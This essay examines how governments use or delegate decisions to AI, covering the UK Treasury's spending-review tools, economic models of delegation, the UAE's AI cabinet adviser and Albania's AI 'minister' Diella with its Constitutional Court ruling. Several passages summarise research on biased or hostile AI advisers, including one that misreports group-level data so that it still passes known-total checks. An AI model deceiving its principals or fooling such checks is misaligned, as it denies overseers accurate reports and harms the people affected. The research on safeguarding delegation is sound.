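The trade-off tool was a dashboard that Darren Jones, the minister in charge of the review, announced in December 2024. In an interview reproduced in Today in the Markets' *Review of £1.2tn in UK public spending will ‘be tight’, minister warns*, Jones said that it flashed when ministers typed in too much money and showed them how much taxes would have to rise to pay for it. Two months later, Grice (2025), in *Let’s play cost-cutting*, described it as an AI tool and reported that Jones called his new methods "HMT GPT", after His Majesty's Treasury.

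In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jones told members of parliament that the dashboard let cabinet ministers see how the totals would change if they moved money from another department's budget to their own. Jones did not call this AI, and none of it needs AI, because a spreadsheet can add up budgets and calculate the tax rise needed to cover an overspend.

The evidence that AI helped with the bids is stronger. In *Treasury*, a written answer to parliament, Murray (2025) lists the Treasury's AI tools, including HMT-GPT and a service that combines economic data for analysts, and says the Treasury was adopting "this modern, digital approach" for the Spending Review. PublicTechnology reported that HMT-GPT would help assess departments' bids, and Dunn wrote after the review that AI had analysed them. Jones told the committee only that the Treasury had used "data and technology"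 to analyse departments' requests. The executive summary of HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) attributes the savings to line-by-line scrutiny by departments and presents AI as an area for spending.

AI probably helped officials work through the bids, but the official statements don't make clear whether it summarised, scored or ranked them. Ranking the bids would go further than the analysis in a summary and come close to recommending who should get the money.

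Jones also described a trial that received less attention, in which the Treasury worked with the London School of Economics and other academics on an algorithm to estimate how much the government would eventually save by spending on prevention. He called the work "still quite academic". Preventive spending often loses out to urgent needs because its benefits are distant and hard to show. A model that put a figure on those benefits could change which bids look affordable, and so might influence budgets more than the dashboard did.

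Ten days before the spending review, Sky News gave ChatGPT the Treasury's published documents and independent projections and asked it to predict the winners and losers. Jones scored the answer at 70 percent, according to Newsio's *Did ChatGPT get the spending review right?* (2025). The chatbot may have guessed so much because much of a budget follows from commitments that are already public. The rest came out of bargaining between ministers, which Jones told the committee could not be removed entirely "unless an AI just decides for us".

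### After the review

Blake (2026) says in *Treasury*, a written answer, that ministers, their political advisers and officials can all use the Treasury's AI tool, HMT-GPT, which runs on Claude and ChatGPT. Rigby (2026), in *Treasury*, says that officials use AI to help draft policy but not legislation. HM Treasury tells staff in its guidance that the tools are not meant to replace colleagues in making decisions.

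In 2026 the Treasury also began to roll out AI agents, and the prime minister has an AI Taskforce. The Treasury set up a group of outside advisers. Civil Service World's *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* reports that the group's first meeting included people from IBM, the AI company Faculty and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the Spending Review* proposes software for the next review that would help departments write their bids and, later, advise them on how strong each bid is. Departments would have a strong incentive to write bids that scored well. If the Treasury used the same software to judge the bids, whoever chose the scoring criteria would influence both sides of the negotiation.

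AI can also check whether a law does what legislators intended. In Estonia, an AI check found a drafting error that was costing the state gambling-tax revenue. This use is safer than most because anyone can confirm a drafting error by reading the law.

### How much the briefing decides

On the scale of delegation, these uses are nearly all analysis.

| Use of AI | Degree of delegation | What people do next |
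|---|---|---|
| ECB inflation model | Analysis | Staff combine it with other evidence, and the Governing Council votes |
| Machine learning at the Bank of England | Analysis | The rate-setting committee votes |
| Bundesbank's MILA | Analysis | Central bankers choose their own words |
| Treasury dashboard (if it counts as AI) | Analysis | Ministers enter and defend their own figures |
| Treasury assessment of bids | Analysis, or a recommendation if the software ranked bids | Officials advise and ministers negotiate |
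| Treasury model of savings from prevention | Analysis | Officials decide whether to rely on the estimates |
| Estonian check of tax law | Analysis | Lawmakers correct the text |

Analysis can still determine a decision if nobody checks the material it is based on. Suppose software condenses a prison service's 30-page bid to half a page and leaves out a warning that the proposed budget would mean closing a prison wing. A minister who reads only the summary may approve the closure without knowing it. The Treasury's email software, which summarises incoming messages and labels some "high risk", poses a smaller risk of the same kind. The Independent reported that it was about 70 percent accurate in tests, which officials considered at least as good as their existing process.

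Human officials also leave things out of briefings, but one official's blind spot affects the papers that official writes, while a flaw in shared software can affect every department's bid in the same way. Ministers may also not notice what is missing. Araujo and colleagues describe research at the Bank of Italy in which people with more education and more familiarity with the bank's economic bulletin tended to prefer summaries written by humans. Readers who know less about a subject may not see what a summary lacks, and many finance ministers are new to their subject.

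The best protection against errors in AI analysis is a competing account of the same facts. The ECB's Governing Council has several forecasts to compare, so one flawed model would probably do limited harm. In a spending review, each department knows its own bid and will complain if the Treasury has misread it. This protection is weaker for people whom no department represents well, and for documents that only the software has read in full.

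Complaints also become harder to settle over time. Chapman and colleagues warn that the data used to train AI tools keep changing, which makes past results difficult to reproduce. If a parliamentary committee asked in 2027 why a bid had looked weak in 2025, officials might be unable to repeat the analysis.

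## Why a political leader would delegate to AI or refuse

British ministers and European central bankers use AI mostly for analysis, and they could stop there. Long before AI could give policy advice, economists were studying why a leader would go further and let a better-informed adviser decide. They had human subordinates in mind, so some of their reasoning changes when the adviser is software.

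### Signing and deciding

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from effective authority, the actual influence over the outcome, which it calls real authority. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of projects, some of them so harmful that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. A boss who learns enough to compare the projects picks one. If only the subordinate has learned enough, the boss approves the subordinate's proposal, because the alternative is to do nothing.

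Suppose a finance minister has time to study one in five decisions properly, and an AI system has a proposal ready for nine in ten. The minister signs every decision, but 72 percent of them (0.8 × 0.9) are AI proposals that the minister has not properly studied. If the minister gets busier and can study only one in twenty, that share rises to more than 85 percent, with no change in the law or the software.

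Aghion and Tirole also explain why a boss might give up the legal right to decide. Subordinates who expect to be overruled put less work into finding good projects, so delegating to them makes them work harder. That reason mostly disappears with AI, since software does the same work whether or not the minister will ignore its memo. It still applies to the people around the AI. Economists who see their minister approve the AI's proposals regardless of their work will probably stop preparing alternatives, and the minister will then be less likely to catch a bad proposal.

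An AI can gain authority over policy without anyone intending it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. In Deimen and Szalay's model, the informed party gets its way whoever holds the formal right to decide. It reports its conclusions honestly but withholds the observations behind them, and the other party accepts the conclusions as stated. A minister who reads only an AI's one-page conclusion is in a similar position to that other party.

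### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a leader can learn from an adviser whose aim differs somewhat from the leader's and whose advice the leader can't check. Suppose a minister must raise the price of petrol, and the right rise could be anything from 0 to 1 dollar a litre, with every figure equally likely. Only the adviser knows the right figure. The minister's loss is the square of the error in dollars, so missing by 20 cents is four times as bad as missing by 10. The adviser's bias, *b*, is the gap between the rise the adviser would choose and the one the minister would choose with the same information.

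A minister who decides alone does best to pick 50 cents, with an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If the minister instead hands the decision to an adviser who may go above a dollar, the price is always too high by the adviser's bias, *b*, and the loss is *b* squared. With a bias of 10 cents, that loss is 0.010.

Asking for advice is worse than handing over the decision. If the minister believed every figure, an adviser who knew that 40 cents was right would say 50. The minister would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would start adding 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing. The minister can therefore believe only a vague message. With a bias of 10 cents, the adviser can credibly say that the right rise is "small" (below 30 cents) or "large" (above 30 cents). The minister then chooses the middle of the range, 15 or 65 cents. When the right rise is exactly 30 cents, the adviser would like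 40, which is 25 cents from either choice, so the adviser gains nothing by lying. The average loss is 0.031.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. At a bias of 30 cents, a second range would have to be $1.20 longer than the first, but the whole scale is only a dollar. No message is then credible, so the advice is worthless and the minister's loss is again 0.083. Delegating would raise the loss to 0.090, so the minister keeps the decision.

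| Adviser's bias | Decide alone | Ask for advice | Hand over | Hand over with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 (ceiling of 90 cents) |
| 20 cents | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (ceiling of 80 cents) |
| 30 cents | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (ceiling of 70 cents) |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) gives the general result that a leader should hand over the decision, rather than ask for advice, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the leader's own uncertainty. Here the dividing line is a bias of about 29 cents, but it falls as the minister knows more. If the ministry's own economists can narrow the right rise down to a range 30 cents wide, picking the middle gives an average loss of only 0.0075, and delegating even to an adviser with a 10-cent bias would be worse. A well-staffed ministry therefore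 has less reason to hand decisions to an AI than one that has lost its economists.

The last column shows why "delegate or refuse" is too narrow a choice. With a bias of 30 cents and a ceiling of 70 cents, the adviser overshoots by 30 cents when the right rise is below 40 cents, and otherwise charges the maximum. The average loss is 0.054, the lowest in the row.

### What changes if the leader can always overrule

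Delegation works in this example only if the minister leaves the adviser's price alone. An adviser that sets 50 cents has revealed that 40 is right, and a minister who can overrule it will be tempted to cut the price to 40. An adviser that expects this will ask for more, so its advice again conveys only "small" or "large", and the loss is 0.031 instead of 0.010. Dessein found that keeping even a veto typically leaves the leader worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme.

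The leader needs to make a credible promise. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) models this promise as a rule, announced at the start, that sets the leader's action for each report the expert might make. Governments find such promises hard to keep, as their record with automatic fuel-pricing formulas shows.

All this assumes that the adviser anticipates the minister's reaction, which language models mostly don't seem to do. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the adviser. They told each model the right value, its own bias and how the game would score it, and the model then sent a message. With a bias of 0.12, theory allows only two distinct messages, but the models tended to state the right value plus 0.12. They did almost the same whether told to maximise their own score or to be honest.

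A minister who knew the bias of such an adviser could subtract it and get close to the right answer, a better result than any in the table. On this evidence, the classic case for handing over the decision is weaker for AI than for people, and asking for advice looks better. That may not last, because the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can be strategically vague, although they weren't until prompted. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory allows, these four named a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. The other models almost never did.

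Outside the laboratory, nobody tells the minister how biased the adviser is. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 20 cents, the minister can do no better than subtract 10 cents from the advised figure. That leaves an error of 10 cents every time and a loss of 0.010, the same as from delegating the decision to an adviser with a known bias of 10 cents.

### An adviser that takes instructions but cannot prove it follows them

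An official's bias usually has a motive that a minister can guess, such as a bigger budget or a promotion. An AI's bias can come from the objective it was given, whatever its training happened to reward, its owner's commercial interests or a careless prompt. The minister can partly counter this bias by giving the AI instructions. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) models similar partial control, where a leader can spend resources to move an agent's preferences between two fixed points but cannot rewrite those preferences. An official who adds "protect poor households" to a prompt is also trying to shift the AI's preferences, but doesn't know how far they have moved.

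Checking an AI's advice against known facts gives limited protection. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which doctors know that 40 percent of patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. They give an AI a trait that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. Suppose that everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A hostile AI can report that two-thirds of the larger group need it and none of the smaller. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report matches the known total, and the doctors treat exactly the wrong people. Similarly, an AI that chose which families should get cash after a subsidy cut could match the national poverty figures and still pick the wrong ones.

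Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many cases the AI can influence. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI can single out 1 percent of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1 percent. A government could apply a similar limit by trying an AI's plan in one small district. But the protection depends on having a clear answer for everyone else. When half the patients need treatment, a false report can change the decision for either the 1 percent or the other 99 percent. The limit is therefore least reliable when ministers are most torn and would most like help.

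A leader who knows only how large an adviser's bias could be can still set limits. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that rules designed for the largest possible bias also protect the leader against every smaller one. But it assumes that the leader knows which way the adviser leans, which may be unclear with an AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every kind of problem requires an AI whose values are almost identical to the leader's. Delegating particular kinds of problems can make sense despite a moderate mismatch in values if the AI is accurate enough to make up for it.

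Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats delegation as a weight between 0 and 1 on the AI's recommendation. If the AI recommends raising a price by 40 cents, the ministry's own method recommends 20, and the weight is a quarter, the price goes up by 25 cents. The weight grows as the AI's record improves, and the AI's own statements of confidence don't count toward that record. In Dixon's simulations, adjusting the weight this way did best when the quality of the AI was unknown or changing. A simpler rule that stuck close to the established method did better when the AI was always poor. The idea is hard to apply to tax policy, because the AI's record takes years to build and there is little reason to change the weight before the next election.

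### What the models leave out

In all of these models the leader wants the right policy, but actual leaders also want to stay in office. Bias is the difference between what the adviser wants and what the leader wants, so an AI that served the public perfectly would look badly biased to a minister with other aims. Under Dessein's rule, that minister would keep the decision.

Elections are one reason an AI's advice differs from what a political leader wants. Ending a fuel subsidy raises fuel prices within days, while better roads or lower debt take years to appear. An AI told to maximise welfare over twenty years will often recommend a different policy from the one a minister who faces voters in eighteen months would choose, and both choices may follow correctly from their objectives.

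Patronage, the use of public money and favours to reward supporters, gives a leader another reason to refuse delegation. An import licence is useful to a leader because the leader can grant it to an ally and take it away. If an AI assigned licences by a published rule, the same firms might get them, but they would no longer owe the leader anything. A leader can therefore lose from delegation even when the AI would make identical choices.

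The wish to avoid blame can lead a politician either to delegate to AI or to refuse. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. An AI is easy to blame for a painful cut, since it has no career to protect and no allies in parliament. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that as algorithms take over more decisions, people may often be unable to hold anyone accountable for harmful ones, which gives those in charge less reason to be careful. The excuse is probably weak for a minister who could have ignored the AI's advice, and stronger where the law lets the system decide.

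On the other hand, if a minister rejects a written recommendation and things go wrong, the opposition can use it against them. A cautious minister may therefore follow such advice against their own judgement, or avoid asking for it.

Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini argue in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) that society does best when unelected officials handle technical tasks, in which ability matters more than effort. But according to their earlier paper, *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005), politicians tend to keep the redistribution that holds their coalition together, along with any policy that brings in private gains or campaign money. They prefer to hand over risky policies so that someone else takes the blame.

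If the same holds for AI, governments will delegate forecasts, and perhaps electricity tariffs in a bad year, but keep control of subsidies, tax exemptions and the division of the budget. Central banks and finance ministries have so far used AI in ways that fit this prediction, but these uses could be explained equally well by forecasting being easier to automate.

### Sound economics and ruinous politics

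A well-meaning leader may also have good reason to refuse correct economic advice. *Economics versus Politics* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2013) gives the example of Kofi Busia, the prime minister of Ghana. In 1971 Ghana was in a deep economic crisis, with an overvalued currency and price controls that kept food cheap in the cities at the farmers' expense. The IMF and the World Bank thought the solution was obvious, and on December 27 Busia signed an agreement with the IMF that included a 44 percent devaluation. Riots and demonstrations followed, and two weeks after the announcement the army overthrew Busia and reversed the devaluation.

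Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Ghana's leaders, including Busia, had never believed these policies were good economics. The policies moved money to city dwellers, whose support a government needed to survive, and leaders used state controls over prices and exchange rates to grant favours that kept allies loyal. An adviser who corrected the prices would therefore also break up the coalition that kept the government in power.

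Something similar happened more slowly in Sierra Leone. IMF austerity in the 1980s left President Joseph Momoh short of public jobs and contracts to give in return for support. In 1990 he sent the army to take over the diamond fields instead, and resentment in the east helped fuel a ten-year civil war.

In Russia, the people who benefited from privatisation caused the damage. By January 1993, 97 percent of Russians had claimed vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. But in 1995 the government pledged its stakes in twelve of the most profitable companies as security for bank loans it never meant to repay. The banks then bought the shares themselves in auctions that shut out other bidders. By 2005, 71 percent of medium and large industrial and communications firms had one shareholder who owned half the stock. Privatisation seems to have been good for the economy at first,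 but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the inequality it produced set off a backlash that helped bring about Vladimir Putin's authoritarian rule.

They make the general point with a two-period model. A policy adopted today affects welfare today, but it also affects who holds power tomorrow and therefore which policies follow. An adviser who counts only today's effect will get the answer wrong whenever the later effect is large. The danger is greatest with reforms that make already dominant groups richer or weaken the groups that hold them in check.

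An AI could give a government bad advice on mining if it were told only to maximise the yield. Sierra Leone's colonial government gave one company almost exclusive rights to the country's diamonds, and the company recovered close to 100 percent of the stones, far more than independent diggers did. In Australia, the authorities let anyone who paid for a licence dig for gold. The diggers organised against the fee, won the vote, and helped to pass the first effective secret ballot in 1856. Such an AI would have recommended Sierra Leone's system for both countries, without considering the diggers' political gains.

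These cases were chosen to illustrate an argument, and Acemoglu and Robinson say that their mechanisms are mainly illustrative. The timing of Ghana's coup, two weeks after a devaluation, suggests a link, but the country was already in crisis, and leaders elsewhere have devalued and survived. The argument also does not support keeping every bad policy. Little of the money spent on fuel subsidies reaches the poor, so ending them would not obviously strengthen the powerful, though a leader who did so might still be forced out.

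### Is good advice what governments lack?

If politics is the obstacle, better advice may change little. The economist Tyler Cowen takes roughly this view of AI in general. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen argued that other constraints matter more as intelligence becomes abundant, and he named humans as the bottleneck. For example, most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the knowledge needed to supply it is not scarce.

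Cowen estimated that government, healthcare, education and nonprofits make up about half of the US economy, and that competitors that use AI well would take perhaps 30 years to replace them. In May 2026 he gave a similar figure, estimating that 40 to 50 percent of the economy would be "very slow to adjust" (Fortune, 2026). Patel objected that China grew by 10 percent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took over, despite its bottlenecks. Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 per person. The example arguably supports Cowen more than Patel, because much of the technology that China adopted had existed for years before its leaders became willing to use it.

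Cowen's argument is mainly about growth, but advice can spread faster than growth because a president can start consulting an AI immediately, while a hospital system takes years to reorganise. Cowen allowed for this in a 2025 interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, saying that poor countries would be able to upgrade everything they do to "world-class intellectual levels" at an affordable price, but that doing so would take "some institutional will". Some countries would use AI well and the rest would fall behind, which could give them a reason to adopt it. When the interviewer raised the Trump administration's tariffs, which almost all economists opposed, Cowen saw more hope in pressure from business groups than in the president starting to listen to economists.

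MacAskill and Moorhouse are much more optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they still expect leaders to be an obstacle. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they consider superintelligent advisers, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Leaders might be slow to use them because of unfamiliarity, distrust, or procurement and privacy rules. Leaders might also expect to dislike the advice "even if it's correct", and follow only the parts that appealed to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity.

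MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that governments remove the rules that keep civil servants from using the best models, and train staff before the most important decisions arrive. AI systems would build up public records of forecasts that people can check, and AI tutors would keep politicians informed. Developers would also write standards for an adviser's character, so that it questions its user's views instead of flattering them, and perhaps declines to help a politician pursue narrow self-interest.

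Most of these remedies would work on a leader who is ignorant or distrustful. They would have done little for Busia, whose problem was the army. The standards for character might even backfire. If an AI refuses to serve a politician's self-interest, its goals are closer to the public's than to the politician's, and the politician can choose a more obliging one. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in a competitive market will prefer honest models. That may be true of most users, but their account of how officials pick advisers suggests politicians could be an exception.

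### Could AI solve the political problem too?

The best reply to all this is that an AI can analyse politics too. An adviser that understood coalitions might have told Busia to devalue in stages, or advised him whom to pay off first.

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests some of the skills this would take. An AI system has to use public records on 1,233 laws, rules and proposals, many of them about technology, to predict whether a measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of interested party it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose. A model trained directly on the records was best at predicting who gains and who loses. Simulated parties that negotiated with each other predicted no better, but they proposed specific deals, stating what each side would offer and what it needed in return. The test covers only published measures and documented behaviour, so it doesn't measure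 whether an AI system can predict what a general will do after a devaluation.

Better predictions could help most where people don't know that a reform would benefit them. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik described this problem in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). In their example, 45 voters in 100 know they will gain from a reform. Of the other 55, 10 will gain and 45 will lose the same amount, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 55 is more likely to lose than to gain, so the reform fails by 55 votes to 45, although 55 people would have gained from it. If an AI could credibly tell the 10 that they would gain, the reform would pass.

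The 45 losers would still need compensation, and protecting the poor often costs far less than a fuel subsidy. They also have to believe that the government will keep paying after the reform, when it no longer needs their consent. An AI can calculate the right sum but can't ensure that a future finance minister pays it. The government can't openly compensate some losers, such as an official who profits from smuggling subsidised fuel across the border. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a "seesaw effect", in which rulers who lose one way of rewarding their allies create another, so a new distortion can use up the savings from a reform.

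A government could instead use AI to try to persuade voters. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent for around two months. They also expect that people who know how persuasive AI has become may grow more stubborn and distrust sound arguments as well as false ones. If a finance ministry used a persuasive chatbot to campaign for its reforms, voters might stop believing its figures.

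An AI that can forecast who gains and who loses from a reform is also useful to a leader who doesn't care about the losers. A minister can use the same forecast to decide whom to compensate or to identify which losers are too scattered or too poor to cause trouble. The government spends least, and can still stay in power, if it pays those people nothing.

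## Leaders who gave AI an official role or consulted it themselves

Some leaders have gone further than buying AI tools for their officials. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave an AI system a seat in its cabinet, Albania's prime minister presented another as a minister, and politicians in Sweden, South Korea and Britain have asked commercial chatbots about government business. These cases should help show whether leaders adopt AI mainly where it adds to their own power or image.

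### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies, whose rulers choose the government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, it would also join the Ministerial Development Council, which sits below the cabinet, and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse their decisions in real time and give technical advice.

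An advisory member presumably has no vote, so officially the system provides analysis and perhaps recommendations. Its reach across federal boards is unusual. The announcement didn't say who would run the system, what objective it would follow or whether it would pool information from different boards. If it pools information, the people who run it could learn what every federal board is discussing. The same system might also advise the state company that proposes a power plant, the ministry that reviews the plan and the cabinet that approves it. All three could then miss the same error in its forecast of electricity demand.

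Evidence that the system has influenced any policy is hard to find. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* describes it as deployed since January 2026 but gives no example of its advice. The government's own accounts of two cabinet meetings that spring list decisions on subjects ranging from health policy to rhinoceros conservation, but don't mention the system. Governments rarely publish the advice their cabinets receive, so this doesn't prove that ministers ignore it. But no recommendation is publicly known, so outsiders can't tell whether ministers have ever accepted or rejected one.

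The same is true of the UAE's plan to use AI in writing laws. The cabinet approved it in April 2025, and Middle East AI News reports that the plan aims to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. Faster drafting could produce better or worse laws. The newsletter doesn't name any law that the system helped write.

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. This goes well beyond advice and would put part of the government's work at the top of the scale of delegation.

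The steps taken so far are more modest. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services for the agents to take over, gave each ministry its role in the project and launched training for 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The list covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, so the agents will probably start with things like permits and applications. There is no sign yet that they will set taxes or divide the budget.

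It may also be hard to tell when the government has reached half. A sector, a service and an operation are not comparable units, and teams headed by ministers will set the targets and choose the indicators. Ministers have a strong reason to count generously, because the government will assess them partly on how fast they adopt the technology. A minister who thought an agent was not ready to decide on business licences would have to weigh that judgement against the risk of a poor assessment.

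Under the UAE's plan, the rulers choose to delegate to AI, and ministers and officials lose discretion as a result. An AI agent that follows central instructions could give the rulers more control over policy than they had when thousands of officials carried it out.

Days after the April announcement, the government reorganised the body that will supervise the change. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* reports that the council is now called the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Its chair is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and the president's brother. The council reviews policies and draft laws before they go to the cabinet and supervises the spread of AI through the federal government. The same small group therefore promotes AI systems, judges how well ministries are adopting them and vets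 policies the systems may have helped produce.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services and documents. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, according to the government, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal.

That month Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella as a minister that would oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services from private companies. Albania hopes to join the European Union (EU) by 2030, and the EU wants it to reduce corruption first. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes Rama as promising that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

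Rama also said that the government was not delegating final decisions or the responsibility to govern. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports that he described Diella's task as processing data and giving answers faster than people can. The two promises are hard to reconcile. If officials make the final choice, a corrupt official can still pick a friend's company, but if they don't, Rama has delegated more than he admitted. The government might come closest to keeping both promises if the best-scoring bid won unless an official rejected it and published the reasons, but Rama did not describe anything so specific.

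On September 18, 2025, the government played parliament a three-minute speech by the Diella avatar, which claimed to have "no personal ambition or interests" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention", so that the opposition argued about an avatar instead of debating the programme.

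Diella's role in procurement has remained mostly a plan. In January 2026, *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, Antena 3's summary of a New York Times report, said that the system would soon gather bids for public contracts and assess which bidder was best qualified. A month later, an IT expert told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that nobody outside the government knew whether developers had trained Diella to work independently. In September 2026, a year after Diella's appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* reported that the procurement chief said the project was still in development.

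The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set the autumn of "next year" as the target for bringing AI into procurement, at least a year after Rama gave Diella the job, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes how the government used a video of the avatar in November 2026 to present its new model of centralised purchasing. So far the public has seen Diella help people use a website and deliver the government's announcements, but has not seen it influence who wins a contract.

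The agency that built Diella also manages the state's digital systems and the contracts for them. In December 2025 a court put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged bid-rigging. A month later Rama said "we must wait and see". Prosecutors have since charged the director, ABC Color reported, but there is no sign that anyone misused Diella.

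The allegations show that a system that compares bids might catch little corruption. According to El País, they include the kidnapping and intimidation of a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a tender. If that happened, software judging the tender would have received one fewer bid and no information about why. Officials can also write a tender's requirements so that only one company meets them, and a system that applies those requirements correctly will choose that company. An AI could perhaps spot suspicious patterns across many tenders, but prosecutors would still have to investigate them, as they already did before Diella existed.

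Rama's government also faces a lawsuit from Anila Bisha, the actor whose face Diella has. She is seeking €1 million in damages from defendants who include Rama and the agency. Bisha signed a contract in December 2024 that, according to her court filing, allowed the use of her image and voice for one year in the e-Albania assistant. She learned that Diella had become a minister while watching the presentation of the new cabinet, and told Shehu that she had worried about what her double would say in parliament. The government says the claim has no basis.

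Diella has been better received abroad. In February 2026 the World Governments Summit in Dubai gave it an award for forward-looking innovation, choosing it from more than 1,500 entries. That same month, protesters in Tirana were demanding Rama's resignation over a wider set of corruption cases that also involved the deputy prime minister.

### What Albania's Constitutional Court decided

President Bajram Begaj's decrees appointing Rama and his cabinet both made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of a virtual minister. The cabinet decree did not list Diella as a member. Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out both provisions. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that is not in the constitution or any law.

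On October 8, 2026, the court rejected the request by a majority. It published its reasons on November 9, and Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) describes them in detail. The judges did not rule on whether the constitution allows an AI minister, because they found that this case was not a proper way to raise that question.

The court can review general rules when a group of lawmakers asks it to. But the two provisions were addressed to one person, Rama, and in the judges' view did not by themselves create any new power or institution. The court therefore could not review them as general rules.

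The court can also settle disputes between state bodies over who holds which power. The lawmakers claimed that the president had intruded on the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament. The 39 were acting in the name of a fifth of the members of parliament. The court replied that this group could not bring such a dispute without showing that the decrees had infringed one of its own powers.

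Finally, the court found that the requirements for becoming a minister did not apply to Diella, because the decrees had not appointed it to the cabinet or to any constitutional office. The court regarded Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, used to process procurement data faster and help prevent unlawful acts. This finding allowed Rama to keep Diella.

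Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes that the court called the case unprecedented and used it to set out what the state may do with AI. The judges said an AI system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to public bodies and officials. They also said those bodies need a clear and predictable legal basis for using AI to exercise power, especially where the results could affect people's rights, duties or legal interests.

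The court also said that public institutions must keep AI under human and institutional supervision, protect personal data, guard against cyberattacks, and prevent discrimination and algorithmic bias. They must be able to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data. The body or official to whom the law gives the power always remains responsible and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

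In procurement, these principles would probably let an official use Diella's ranking of bids as advice. Letting the ranking decide by default might also be lawful if a statute provided for it and a named official could stop an award and had to answer for it. A system that awarded contracts with no official responsible would almost certainly be unlawful. The principles also prevent officials from escaping legal responsibility by blaming the algorithm, but they do less to stop an official from approving every ranking without reading it.

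It is uncertain how strongly the principles will bind later governments, because the court could have rejected the case without them. One judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped once it found that the provisions were not general rules. The judge warned that the court had gone on to address questions the lawmakers had not asked, and that a future court might turn away people who do ask them because it considers the matter already decided.

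Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that they wanted the court to rule on the substance of the case. They argued that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of politics or image, because in their view the title conflicted with the laws on how the cabinet and the administration are organised.

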